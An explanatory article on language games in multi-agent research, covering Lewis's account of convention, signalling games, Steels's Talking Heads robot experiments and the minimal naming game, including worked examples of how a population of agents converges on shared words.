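# Language games and the naming game: how populations of agents built to communicate come to share words

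## What a language game is and what its agents are given in advance

In research on artificial agents, a language game is a scripted exchange in which one agent uses words to get something done with another, usually to draw its attention to an object. In the best-known kind, the naming game, a speaker and a hearer try to agree on what to call a thing. Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher working in Brussels and Paris, devised it in the mid-1990s to study how a group could form a vocabulary without anyone designing it. Researchers have since run versions with robots, simulated agents that are little more than lists of words, paid volunteers and language models. The participants often come to share names. How much that result explains depends on what the agents had before the first exchange, and a good part of that is built into the script, where it is easy to overlook.

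### How a group can agree without a meeting

People cannot have settled on the first names by agreement, because reaching an agreement already takes language. Bertrand Russell made this point in 1921, writing that one can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" resolving to call a cow a cow (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). Engineers face a milder form of the problem when software agents need common terms, a case Steels (1998) considered in *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*. The designers could write the vocabulary beforehand, but new agents and new things to talk about keep arriving, and there is no central point from which to update every agent. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, therefore asked how a group settles its conventions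 "without a central coordinator and without telepathy".

The philosopher David Lewis worked out an answer in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Convention for One* (2026) argues against Lewis that a single person can have conventions with her own past and future selves, but it still treats his account as arguably the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people can match their actions in several ways and gain from any of them. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and do not care whether they eat at Luigi's or at Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Once they have fallen into the habit of meeting at Luigi's, each has a reason to go there because the other will.

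For Lewis, a convention is a habit of this sort shared by a population. Everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and prefers that everyone conform, provided at least all but one do. There must also be another possible habit, incompatible with the actual one, that would have served in the same way. This condition makes conventions arbitrary, as names are. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

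That is a demanding requirement for people, and even more so for a program with a list of words. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that an isolated society's words would still be conventional even if its members believed, as a matter of religion, that theirs was the only possible language. Simulations also count against the requirement. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* (Spike, Stadler and colleagues, 2016) reviews work by Barr in which populations were more likely to converge on one system when agents used only what they had learned from their own exchanges than when they had information about the whole group. Agents in a naming game have no beliefs about what others expect. They fit Lewis's account only in their behavior, in that each comes to use a word because others do, and a different word would have worked as well.

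### Signals that carry no information

Lewis also devised a small game to show how a signal could acquire a meaning. One player, the sender, sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals, neither of which means anything at the start. The other player, the receiver, sees the signal but not the state and chooses one of two responses. Each state has one correct response. If the receiver picks it, both players get 1, and otherwise both get 0.

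With two states, two signals and two responses, the sender has four possible rules for assigning a signal to each state, and the receiver has four for assigning a response to each signal. Of the sixteen pairings, two always produce the correct response. Lewis called these signalling systems, and they differ only in which signal goes with which state. Two other pairings always produce the wrong response. If the states are equally likely, the remaining twelve are right half the time, no better than guessing.

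Some of those uninformative pairings are nonetheless stable. Suppose the second state occurs nine times in ten, the sender always transmits the same signal, and the receiver always gives the response that suits the second state. Their average payoff is 0.9. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would ignore an informative signal and the sender's constant signal gives the receiver no information to use. Game theorists call an arrangement that no player can improve on alone a Nash equilibrium, and one in which the signals carry no information a pooling equilibrium.

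Lewis's players reason their way to a solution. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, replaced the reasoning with selection. In his basic model, the share *x* of the population using a rule changes at the rate *x* × (the rule's payoff − the average payoff), which can represent breeding or the imitation of successful neighbours. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture of rules ends in a signalling system. With unequal odds, some mixtures end in pooling. With three states, three signals and three responses, a population can get stuck even when the odds are equal, typically with one signal used for two states. Populations can therefore fail to communicate well even though sender and receiver have exactly the same interests and nobody needs persuading to send or to respond.

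Agents in the naming game can invent new words from a practically unlimited stock, so two objects rarely end up with the same name. The game therefore largely avoids homonymy (one signal for several meanings), which is the usual problem in the signalling game. Its own usual problem is synonymy (several words for one meaning), because agents who have never met each coin their own word for the same object.

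### From Wittgenstein to a script

The phrase "language game" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used it to argue that words get their meaning from their part in particular activities. Steels (2001), in *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, illustrated this with chess, where knowing what "queen" means is knowing what the piece does in the game. He also gave the example of a dinner at which Mary says "salt" to her neighbour Pierre, and perhaps points. The word is only a small part of what Pierre has to take in, along with the table, the gesture and what Mary probably wants. If he hands her the water, both can see that something went wrong, and Pierre, who may be a French speaker, has a chance to learn what "salt" means.

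Steels took from this the shared situation, the mixture of words with gestures and actions, and the possibility of failure and repair. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020), in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, describe Wittgenstein's games as simplified pictures of real language, and those of computer science as minimal algorithms that reproduce some of the main features of real language. Such an algorithm only has to specify each next step, so its agents don't need a use for what they name, as Mary has for the salt.

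An agent is a program, with or without a robot body, that keeps its own memory of words. The population is the set of agents that can meet. In each episode, one agent acts as speaker and another as hearer, and agents usually take both roles over many episodes. The lexicon update is the change that the speaker or hearer makes to its words afterwards. The literature often calls this alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the conditions that make the exercise worth doing: agents cannot access one another's internal states or broadcast to the group, and only the agents in an episode can learn from it.

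In Steels's 1998 version, each agent gives every pairing of word and object a score between 0 and 1. The speaker picks an object, points to it, and says its highest-scoring word for that object. The hearer then indicates which object it thinks best fits the word and the pointing. If the hearer chooses correctly, both agents raise the score of the pairing they used. The speaker also lowers the scores of its other words for that object, and the hearer lowers the scores that link the same word to other objects. If the hearer chooses the wrong object, both agents lower the score of the pairing they used. A hearer that does not know the word may adopt it.

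Steels ran this with 20 agents and 20 objects. After 500 games, most exchanges were still failing, and the leading word for one object was "de", which a tenth of the agents preferred. By 1,000 games, a fifth preferred "bopo", which had overtaken it. After another 3,000 games, 95 per cent preferred "ki". No agent had an overview of the population's preferences. Words that succeed get used more, and words that more agents use succeed more often, so small leads grow.

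### Learning from peers or breeding better communicators

In that model, poor communication only lowers a word's score, but in another family of models it affects whether agents survive and breed. *The synthetic modeling of language origins* (Steels, 1997) describes an early example by MacLennan. Its agents are born with a table that pairs signals with situations. One agent perceives a situation and may emit a signal, and another looks the signal up in its own table to predict the situation, which it cannot see. Correct predictions improve its chances of surviving and breeding, and its offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' tables. In a population of 100, average fitness rose 50-fold through inheritance alone and 150-fold when agents could also correct their tables after a mistake.

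Baronchelli and colleagues call the breeding models sociobiological and the peer-learning models sociocultural. A model by Nowak and colleagues combines the two, with children learning their signals from their parents and parents who communicate well having more children. Selection spreads a good signalling habit over generations, because agents that have it produce more offspring. When peers learn from each other, individuals change their own habits, so the same agents can go from no shared words to consensus within one run.

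The breeding models do at least include a reason why communication benefits the agents, but only because their designers put it there. Steels remarks that in MacLennan's experiments successful communication brings a direct benefit "by design".

### Form, formation and origin

Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Computational Tool for Language Evolution Research*, divide the study of language evolution into three parts. The first is the form of a language, meaning its sounds, words and grammar. The second is formation, the process by which such forms come about, whether through learning, culture or biology. The third is origins, the biological and environmental conditions that could have started that process.

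A naming game models the formation of a language by showing how a population gets from many competing words to few, or to one. It explains little about the language's form, since the designer has already decided that the language will consist of names for objects. It doesn't explain the language's origins, because the two agents in the first episode are already playing, and Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer note that such models rarely address why agents communicate. Steels had listed this gap among his field's open problems in *Evolving grounded communication for robots* (2003): the experiments assume agents that are able to play, "but how do the games themselves emerge?"

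### What "built to want to communicate" means

Descriptions of these models often give the agents motives that are mostly absent from the rules. Steels wrote in 1998 that his games "assume that the speaker wants to identify an object" to the hearer. Loreto, Baronchelli and Puglisi (2010), in *Mathematical Modeling of Language Games*, explain that agents must align their vocabularies "to obtain the benefit of cooperating through communication". Yet the naming game they go on to define has no payoff. After a success, the two agents only trim their word lists.

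In most of these models, an agent "built to want to communicate" is one whose program has no branch for doing anything else. A scheduler takes the place of a motive. It is the part of the program that picks two agents, usually at random, and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. In his lecture slides, *Intelligence artificielle et modèles théoriques de l'origine du langage*, Steels describes this step in one line, which is to select two random agents "and let them play a language game". The agents cannot decline to play, the speaker cannot keep quiet or mislead on purpose, and the hearer cannot ignore what it hears.

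Whatever makes the agents in a model communicate can be called their communicative drive. It may be a fixed rule, as it is here, an instruction to a language model, a payment to a volunteer, or a reward that a learning agent is trained to earn. The term does not imply that an agent has feelings or intentions.

Modellers who want to know how words spread have good reason to build in the drive to communicate and hold participation fixed, but the resulting consensus does not explain why anyone began to talk. Steels has been explicit about this. In a 2014 chapter, a page of which is reproduced in the same slides, he writes that models of how lexicons start only work under "a strong assumption of sociality". Agents must cooperate, be able to take each other's perspective, and trust others enough to adopt their words. He leaves open how such sociality arose, as he had in *Is sociality a crucial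 prerequisite for the emergence of language?* (2009), where he asks instead whether communication gets going at all without it, and how much cheating a language could tolerate.

### Five questions to ask of any case

Experiments with naming games differ a good deal in what their designers supplied. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. What makes the agents take part? A person working for money can stop trying, and a learning agent may find that silence pays better. An agent in the hands of a scheduler has no such option.

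2. Who fixed the roles and the channel? Steels's 1998 agents share an alphabet from the start and have a procedure for speaking and another for listening. Where evolution has to produce both, it faces a problem that Cambier and colleagues describe: a signal is useless without a suitable response and a response is useless without the signal, so either one may die out before the other appears.

3. How does the hearer know which object was meant? In the 1998 game, perfect pointing singles out one object with certainty, while no pointing at all leaves every object equally likely. Simulations can have perfect pointing for nothing. For physical robots, Steels found it "extraordinarily difficult" to get two parties to attend to the same thing.

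4. How do the agents learn whether the exchange worked? Spike and colleagues separate two arrangements that look alike when all goes well. If a shared reward is the only evidence, a failure tells the hearer that its guess was wrong and no more. If the speaker then points to the object, the hearer also learns what the right answer was. In a further group of models learners simply observe words paired with meanings, and success plays no part in the learning.

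5. Do their interests coincide? Let one of the two friends get 2 at Luigi's and 1 at Fabio's, and the other the reverse. Meeting still beats not meeting, but each now has a stake in where. The usual naming game has no such conflict. No agent is better off if its own word wins, and none can profit by misleading another, so agreement among them is no evidence of what agents with something to gain would do.

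## The Talking Heads: robots that name what they see

Steels's first language game, from 1995, used simulated agents rather than robots. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes how the agents occupied positions on a two-dimensional grid and had to develop words for picking one another out, by name or by position. In principle each agent could face a different way, so that a neighbour on one agent's left would be on another's right. To keep things simple, Steels gave them a common point of view by having them all face north. The agents also shared some names for one another from the start, and used these to work out what the new words for positions meant.

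Steels came to language from robotics. In *The Talking Heads experiment*, a book whose first part dates from 1999, Steels (2015) recalls years of building small vehicles that learned to avoid obstacles and find a charging station. Critics saw little more in them than "rat intelligence", and he thought they were right. In the summer of 1995 he began to suspect that language was what the robots lacked. From 1997, his groups in Brussels and Paris developed the Talking Heads, robots that had to name things they saw through cameras. The two agents in a game saw the scene from slightly different angles, and new agents started with no words or categories.

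### Two cameras and a whiteboard

Each site had two robots, each made up of a camera on a motorised mount, a computer and a loudspeaker. They stood about a metre apart in front of a magnetic whiteboard, where people could stick and rearrange coloured triangles, circles and rectangles. One screen showed a camera's view, and another showed the categories of the agent currently using that camera.

The agents were software. Before each game, the system loaded two of them into the robots. Afterwards it removed them, and they either stayed at the same site or travelled over the internet to another. Steels called this teleporting. It let a few pairs of cameras serve a large population at a time when colonies of roaming robots were not feasible, and it exposed agents to different boards under different light. Two agents could play only when both were in robots at the same site.

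People kept rearranging the shapes, so names for individual objects would have been of little use. Words stood for categories, such as "left" or "dark", that a speaker could apply to whatever was on the board. The hearer had to get from the word to a category, and then from the category to a shape in its own camera image. It found out which shape the speaker meant, but never which category the speaker had used. Steels called this the guessing game. In the book he keeps "naming game" for an easier task, in which the speaker tells the hearer the category after a failure.

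### One guessing game, step by step

Once the control program has assigned the two roles, the speaker points its camera at a random part of the board and keeps the view if it contains at least two clear shapes. It then transmits the point it is looking at, and the hearer turns its own camera there. Both agents divide their images into shapes and measure each shape on several scales from 0 to 1, including horizontal position, height, width, area and darkness.

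The speaker now chooses one shape as its topic. In one of Steels's examples, which uses computer-generated shapes instead of camera images, the scene holds three rectangles and the topic is the darkest, with a darkness of 0.97 against 0.19 and 0.22 for the other two. The speaker looks for the scale on which the topic stands out most, which is the one with the largest distance between the topic's value and the nearest value of any other shape. Steels calls this distance saliency. For darkness it is 0.97 − 0.22 = 0.75. Width comes next at a little under 0.4, and horizontal position, at 0.03, barely sets the topic apart.

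Next the speaker needs a category that fits the topic and nothing else in view. It has already divided the darkness scale in half, so anything between 0.5 and 1 counts as dark, and only the topic falls in that range. The speaker transmits "pokuneso", its highest-scored word for dark. The hearer looks up the word, finds that it also means dark in its own vocabulary, and applies that category to its own view, which leaves one rectangle. The hearer points to the rectangle by aiming its camera, the speaker confirms that it is the topic, and the game succeeds.

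In a camera image, the topic and the other objects can all fall in the same half of a scale. In one real scene, the topic was a circle at horizontal position 0.27 and the other circle was at 0.16, so both were in the left half. The agents therefore stretch most scales to fit the scene, using (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), which moves the circles to 1 and 0. The topic now counts as "right" because it is further right than the other circle. After this step, two agents whose cameras give them somewhat different numbers will often arrive at the same category. Steels left the colour scales unstretched because colour categories worked better on the actual values.

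A game can fail at several points, and the repair depends on where it fails. If the speaker has no category that singles out the topic, it makes new ones. If it has a category but no word for it, it may coin one from random syllables. If the hearer doesn't have the word, finds that it fits more than one shape, or points to the wrong shape, the speaker points to the topic. The hearer then looks for a category that would have singled out that shape and stores the word with that category.

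Steels, Kaplan and colleagues explain in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning* that a robot points by transmitting the direction in which it is looking, so the other agent does not have to infer it from how the camera is turned. The agents therefore achieved joint attention, which Steels found so hard to achieve with physical robots, partly through a second channel that worked from the first game.

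### How the scores change

Scores change much as in Steels's 1998 game, except that words are paired with categories instead of objects, and the scores change in steps of 0.1. After a success, each agent raises the score of the pairing it used and lowers the scores of that pairing's rivals (the speaker's other words for the category, the hearer's other categories for the word). After a failure, only the score of the pairing used is lowered. The literature calls the lowering of rivals' scores lateral inhibition.

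Suppose the speaker has four words for dark, and the hearer links one of them, "pama", to two categories. The starting scores below come from an example by Steels.

| Pairing | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker: "pama" for dark | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Speaker: "coba" for dark | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Speaker: "zapo" for dark | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Speaker: "bila" for dark | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
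| Hearer: "pama" as dark | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hearer: "pama" as large | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

One success widens the gap between "pama" and "coba" from 0.5 to 0.7. The speaker's subtractions work against synonymy, and the hearer's against homonymy, which Steels calls ambiguity. The hearer doesn't lower the scores of its other words for dark, so it may understand "pama" but use another word when it speaks. Steels also considered a stronger rule, in which both agents lower the scores of both kinds of rival, but this takes more processing.

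The last column covers the case where both agents take "pama" to mean dark, but their views of the board differ enough that the hearer picks the wrong shape. Neither agent can tell whether the word or the difference in views caused the failure, so both lower their score for a good pairing by 0.1.

### Where the categories come from

An agent makes categories by splitting scales. The first split of the height scale gives it "short" (0 to 0.5) and "tall" (0.5 to 1), and splitting the lower half again gives "very short" and "medium short". Steels calls the result a discrimination tree, and each scale has its own. To find a category for a topic, the agent works down from the top of a tree until it reaches a branch that contains the topic and no other shape. If no single branch does this, the agent can combine two, such as "short" and "wide".

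Steels tested this on single agents in the discrimination game, which has no words and no partner. The agent picks a topic and succeeds if it can find a category for it. In one early game the agent had split only height and width, each once at 0.5. The three shapes had heights of 0.413, 0.410 and 0.163, and their widths were also below 0.5, so all three counted as short and narrow and the game failed.

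After a failure like this, the agent grows its trees by splitting a category it has recently applied. It does this without analysing what went wrong, because the new halves may be useful later. It adds branches faster as failures increase and prunes little-used ones faster as successes increase. One agent reached 100 per cent success within 500 games on scenes of three to six shapes. When Steels showed an agent only rectangles of the same grey, it never developed its trees for greyness or for how fully a shape fills its bounding box. It began to develop them once he added circles and triangles.

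Steels presented this as an alternative to two old accounts of categories, the rationalist view that they are innate and the empiricist view that people learn them by abstracting what many examples have in common. In his model, branches grow more or less blindly and survive if they are useful, much as variants do in natural selection.

But the agents had less room to differ than the comparison suggests. Steels supplied the scales, and every agent split them at the same midpoints, so two agents that both had a category for dark shapes drew the line in the same place. This helped them a good deal in agreeing on words. Steels and colleagues found that agents could also single out topics with randomly structured trees, prototypes or neural networks, but the agents' categories then differed more, and the population had more trouble settling on shared words.

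The words also influence the categories. An agent scores each category by dividing its successful uses in language games by all its uses. A speaker that could describe its topic equally well as short or as dark chooses the category with the better-established word. That category then gets more use, and the agent is less likely to prune it.

### Several words for a category, several categories for a word

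Synonyms appeared early in a simulation with ten agents. One agent invented "notabefe" to mean dark in game 76, another invented "vivevobo" in game 79, and a third invented "faluleru" in game 88. The inventor of "notabefe" then learned "faluleru" from its inventor. By game 101 it scored "faluleru" at 0.2 and its own word at 0, so it used "faluleru". Other agents briefly revived "notabefe", and in game 140 another agent coined "sopine". By chance, "faluleru" came up slightly more often, and success raised its score. After 2,000 games it had become the population's preferred word.

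Homonymy arises because the hearer has to guess what a word means. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined an anthropologist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a white rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, white, or running animal. A hearer in the guessing game has the same problem whenever several categories single out the topic.

Steels shows this happening between two agents. In game 9 the first agent coined "puxazi" for a square in the upper half of the scene. The square was also lighter than the other shape, and the second agent stored the word as "light". Two games later the second agent used "puxazi" for a light rectangle. The first agent took it to mean "upper", which also fit the rectangle, so the game succeeded and neither agent had any reason to change. In game 14 the first agent used the word for a triangle in the upper half. Two of the three shapes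 were light, so the second agent could not tell which one the first agent meant. After the first agent pointed, the second stored "tall" as a further meaning of "puxazi", although it already had a word for "tall".

After 30 games, neither agent gave "upper" a positive score as a meaning of "puxazi". After 200 games, the word meant "light" to both. Its inventor had adopted the other agent's misunderstanding, and the pair had a new word, "rugomoto", for the upper half. The score rule favours whichever meaning works between the two agents, regardless of what the inventor intended.

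Meanings that usually go together take much longer to separate. In the public run, "bozopite" could mean either large in area or wide, because large shapes tend to be wide. The two meanings competed for 250,000 games until one won. The agents could learn the difference only from shapes that fitted one meaning but not the other, such as a tall, narrow shape. Steels and colleagues also found that agents did not reach a highly coherent vocabulary if too many categories fitted each scene. The agents are designed to prefer salient scales so that there are fewer plausible guesses.

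### What the simulations measured

Steels tracked two measures. Communicative success is the share of recent games that succeed. Lexical coherence is the share of agents that prefer the most popular word for a category, averaged over all categories. Success can be high even when coherence is low. For example, an American who says "sidewalk" usually understands "pavement", so a conversation with a British speaker can succeed every time even though they prefer different words.

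In the easier naming game, where the speaker reveals the category after a failure, five agents with five categories agreed on every word within 250 games. With 20 agents and 20 categories, success passed 95 per cent after about 5,000 games and reached 100 per cent after about 10,000. Coherence in such a population was 0.835 after 3,000 games. It rose more slowly once success was high, because agents that understand all the words in use stop failing. After that, the more common words gain only because agents hear them more often.

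Newcomers learned the vocabulary by playing the game, as its founders had. Steels let 20 agents settle on words for 20 categories and then changed the population at different rates.

| Change to the population | Result |
|---|---|
| One new agent every 1,000 games | A dip in success, then recovery, with the same words |
| One new agent every 100 games | Success of around 70 per cent, and a vocabulary starting to break up |
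| One new agent every 50 games | No shared vocabulary |
| One agent replaced every 1,000 games | The same words after nine replacements |

New agents coined words of their own, but these rarely survived against the words everyone else was using. When new agents arrived too fast, they met too many other newcomers and had little chance to learn the established words. Steels and colleagues saw the same when agents were replaced. A population of 20 coped with one replacement every 100 games but lost its vocabulary with one every 10. New categories had a similar effect. The population kept up with one new category every 1,000 games, but its success plummeted with one every 100.

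The guessing game is harder because nobody reveals the category. Two agents that used only the most salient scale still reached almost 100 per cent success after 500 games. Their first words were for broad distinctions such as dark and light or short and tall, and words for finer ones like "very narrow" took longer to establish. When Steels let the agents choose among several salient scales, they again became successful, though their success rate dipped whenever a new category needed a word.

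### The public runs of 1999 and 2000

The first public run opened in Antwerp on 27 June 1999, as part of the Laboratorium exhibition, and closed on 3 October. Sites in other cities, including Paris, Brussels and Tokyo, were connected to it. People could launch agents through a website, send them from site to site and teach them words.

Steels and colleagues report that agents in this run played 400,000 games using real cameras, while the population grew steadily to just under 2,000. Each game had two agents, so each agent played about 400 games on average. A shared vocabulary appeared within days and lasted to the end, despite technical faults and the constant arrival of new agents. The agents created 8,000 words and 500 categories but came to use only about 100 of the words regularly. Eight of these formed a key vocabulary, four for colours and brightness and four for left, right, up and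 down. Finer distinctions, such as those that depended on subtle differences in light, tended to fail when an agent saw the board from another angle, so words for them did not spread. Agents that mostly stayed at one site also developed some words of their own.

A second run began in January 2000 with the exhibition N01SE in Cambridge and London, and continued until August, with an installation at the Palais de la Découverte, a science museum in Paris. At first, people launched so many agents at once that no shared language could form, as one would expect from the simulations, but one emerged later. The team estimated that close to 300,000 people saw the robots in action. Visitors launched nearly 6,000 agents.

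These runs are good evidence that a vocabulary can survive real cameras and a changing population, but weaker evidence that one can arise without human words. Over 90,000 games, the winning word for one category was "wogglesplat", which probably came from a visitor, since the agents built their own words from simple syllables, as in "wabido". The agents still had to spread it and settle on it themselves. *Crucial factors* gives no overall success rate for the public run, so the run is hard to compare with the simulations.

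### What Steels built in, and why

The agents began without words or categories, but with nearly everything else they needed to play.

| Part of the game | Supplied by the designers | Left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | A script for each role and a program that picks the players | Nothing |
| Seeing | Cameras, image processing and the scales | Nothing |
| Categories | Splitting at midpoints, and rules for growth and pruning | Which splits to make and keep |
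| Words | Syllables, error-free transmission and the score rule | Which words to coin and prefer |
| Joint attention | Transmission of the direction of a robot's gaze | Nothing |
| Feedback | The speaker's check, and its pointing after a failure | Guessing which category the speaker used |

Steels was open about this and defended it as a method, comparing it to putting up scaffolding. A researcher divides the problem into perception, categories and words, and works on one part while assuming the others are already solved. They also start from idealised conditions and make them more realistic one step at a time. Steels named four things a researcher can make easier or harder: the population, the world and how agents perceive it, the agents' mental equipment, and the transmission of words. When a step proved too large, his team went back to a simpler set-up until the agents could cope again.

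Steels himself raised the concern that parts which work separately may not work together. Perception, categories and words constrain one another, so joining them takes more than connecting outputs to inputs. This is also why he built robots. In a simulation, the researcher models the world as well as the agents, and may leave out conditions that would make the agents fail. He compared working with robots to testing an aircraft design by building the plane and flying it.

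Steels did remove some of the agents' supports. His naming game gives agents direct access to meanings, his guessing game withdraws it, and the robots add two differing camera views. Steels and colleagues also measured the effects of two supports, reliable pointing and accurate word transmission. In simulations with 20 agents and 10 meanings, no vocabulary formed while pointing was highly unreliable. One formed once they made pointing exact, and it then survived a return to unreliable pointing. Errors in transmitting words had much the same effect. In the robots, however, pointing errors destroyed an established vocabulary after a camera moved and its pointing went out of calibration. The simulation may therefore overstate how well an established language can do without good pointing.

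The agents' drive to communicate remained built in throughout. Steels suggests embedding the game in a larger setting where survival depends on communicating, citing a 1991 simulation by Werner and Dyer as an example. That is a reasonable plan for further work, but the Talking Heads have no such setting. They also cannot deceive each other about the topic, because the speaker has to register its choice with the monitoring program before speaking.

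Steels and colleagues defend leaving this out by saying that they are studying how a language forms, not why. Their agents form one without any model of what others think, but they can do so only by following a shared script for taking turns, pointing and checking.

### From whiteboards to wine and credit cards

Later work has mostly made the categories more flexible. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) notes that moving the naming game from simulation to the real world required more robust models. In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (2024), Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues addressed one weakness of the Talking Heads, their reliance on similar sensors and identical midpoints.

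Their agents represent each word's concept as a set of weighted Gaussian distributions instead of splitting scales. For every sensor, an agent stores the typical value, the usual spread around it, and a weight for how much that sensor matters. The agents came to use the word "zapose" for medium-sweet wines. It depends only on residual sugar, with a mean of 0.137 and a standard deviation of 0.012. Each agent works out its own values and weights, so two agents can share a word without having identical concepts.

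The team ran six experiments on three datasets: 85,000 scenes of geometric objects, chemical analyses of Portuguese wines, and about 250,000 credit card transactions.

1. In the baseline experiment, agents succeeded in about 99.6 per cent of games on all three collections after a million interactions.
2. The agents applied their concepts to combinations of attributes they had not met before.
3. Agents with different sets of sensors still communicated with a high degree of success.
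4. Some sensors suddenly failed, and the established vocabulary helped the population cope.
5. The agents' readings differed, as they would with noisy or uncalibrated sensors, and the method proved robust to this.
6. The agents went on learning without losing what they had learned earlier.

The three-page conference paper gives a success rate only for the first of these, so it does not show how much a broken sensor lowers the rate. The "sensors" are columns in a table of data, so no camera can be knocked out of position and no pointing can go wrong. After every game, successful or not, the speaker reveals its topic to the hearer. These agents tolerate far more variation in what they perceive than the Talking Heads do, but they can more easily attend to the same thing.

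The same Brussels laboratory has since moved to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations of networks in which every agent can both speak and listen. The agents played language games with sets of colours, photographs of everyday scenes and celebrity faces. A speaker rates each word by how closely it matches the topic, minus how closely it matches the most similar other object in view. It then tends to choose words with high ratings. This method does roughly what saliency and discrimination trees do together, but without fixed boundaries between categories.

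Both agents receive a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The speaker learns only from successes, whereas Steels's speakers also lowered a word's score after a failure. The listener learns from both, because it finds out the topic when it guesses wrong. It also practises producing the speaker's word in the same situation. Toquebiau and colleagues found that this method works in large populations, and that languages are easier to learn when the agents agree on them more closely. But their agents choose from a fixed set of symbols and cannot coin new ones. Steels had warned that a fixed stock of words makes agreement much harder, because a population can get stuck with a poor way of assigning them to meanings.

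## The minimal naming game: how one word wins

The Talking Heads experiment was too complicated for anyone to calculate how its vocabulary would develop, and simulations with 5 or 20 agents gave little idea of what 10,000 would do. In 2006, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues removed the scores in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Steels was one of the team, and the others worked in physics and mathematics departments in Rome. The agents in this minimal naming game keep only a list of words, and the population still settles on a single word. One can follow a small run by hand, prove that the game always ends in consensus, and estimate how long a population of a given size will take.

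*Complex system approach to language games* (Baronchelli, Caglioti and colleagues, 2006) gives a similar example. People at first used several names for unwanted e-mail, including "junk mail" and "spam", but after a while almost everyone said "spam", for no apparent reason.

### The rules

Each agent has an inventory, the list of words it currently holds for an object. All inventories start empty. Each episode pairs a random speaker with a random hearer, who follow these steps:

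1. If the speaker's inventory is empty, it invents a word and stores it. Otherwise it picks one of its words at random, each with the same probability.
2. The speaker transmits the word to the hearer.
3. If the hearer has the word, the episode is a success, and both agents delete every other word they hold for the object.
4. If the hearer does not have the word, the episode is a failure. The hearer adds the word to its inventory, and the speaker's inventory stays as it was.

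The 2006 model allows for many objects, and the speaker starts by choosing one, but the team simulated the game with only one object. An agent that names a chair and a lamp keeps a separate list of words for each, and the lists can interfere only if the same word appears in both. Baronchelli and colleagues assume a stock of possible words so large that this practically never happens. An episode about the lamp therefore doesn't change anyone's list for the chair, and a game with ten objects is ten separate games whose episodes are mixed together.

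### Four agents, eight episodes

Suppose the population consists of Ann, Ben, Cas and Dee. The table shows every inventory after each episode of one possible run.

| Episode | Exchange | Ann | Ben | Cas | Dee | Words held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann invents "wa" and says it to Ben: failure | wa | wa | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | Cas invents "mo" and says it to Dee: failure | wa | wa | mo | mo | 4 |
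| 3 | Ben says "wa" to Cas: failure | wa | wa | mo, wa | mo | 5 |
| 4 | Cas says "mo" to Dee: success | wa | wa | mo | mo | 4 |
| 5 | Dee says "mo" to Ben: failure | wa | wa, mo | mo | mo | 5 |
| 6 | Cas says "mo" to Ben: success | wa | mo | mo | mo | 4 |
| 7 | Dee says "mo" to Ann: failure | wa, mo | mo | mo | mo | 5 |
| 8 | Ann says "mo" to Ben: success | mo | mo | mo | mo | 4 |

After episode 3, "wa" led "mo" by three holders to two. It lost its lead because Cas, who had both words, happened to say "mo" to Dee, who knew it. If Cas had said "wa", Dee would have added it, and all four agents would have held "wa". Chance also decided episode 8, when Ann was as likely to say "wa" as "mo". Saying "wa" would have put that word back into Ben's inventory and raised the total to six.

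The total number of words held is a poor guide to how close the agents are to consensus. It was four after episodes 2, 4 and 6, when the population was still using two different words. After episode 8 nothing can change, because every speaker has to say "mo" and every hearer knows it. "Wa" can't come back, because agents invent words only when their inventories are empty.

### Invention, spread and sudden agreement

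For larger populations, Baronchelli and colleagues tracked the total number of words the agents held, the number of different words, and the success rate. Averaged over 3,000 runs with 1,000 agents, these measures show three phases.

In the first phase, agents invent words. Most early episodes pair two agents that have never played, so the speaker invents a word and both agents add it to their inventories. An agent invents a word only if it is the speaker in its first episode, because a first-time hearer learns the speaker's word. The two roles are equally likely, so about half the agents invent a word, which gives around 500 words in a population of 1,000. *The Naming Game on the complete graph* (Foxall, 2017) proves that in large populations of N agents, the number of words ever invented stays close to N/2. It also proves that the last agent gets its first word after about ½ × N × ln N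 episodes, or roughly 3,500 for 1,000 agents.

The roughly 500 words then spread to more agents, so inventories grow. Nearly every episode fails, because agents at this stage usually share a word only if they have met before, and few of the roughly N²/2 possible pairs have met. In simulations the success rate after *t* episodes is about 3*t*/N², so 1,000 agents who have played 10,000 episodes succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

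Agreement comes suddenly. The total number of words peaks and starts to fall as successful games delete words faster than failed games add them. Shortly afterwards, the success rate rises sharply towards 100 per cent, and all but one of the words disappear. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (Marchetti, Heinsalu and Patriarca, 2020) reports the same three phases in 1,200 simulations of 1,000 agents each.

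In a 2008 analysis, Baronchelli and colleagues found that most agents within a run settle on a word at about the same time, but that this time varies widely between runs. The time at which the total number of words peaks in a run is a poor predictor of when that run will reach consensus.

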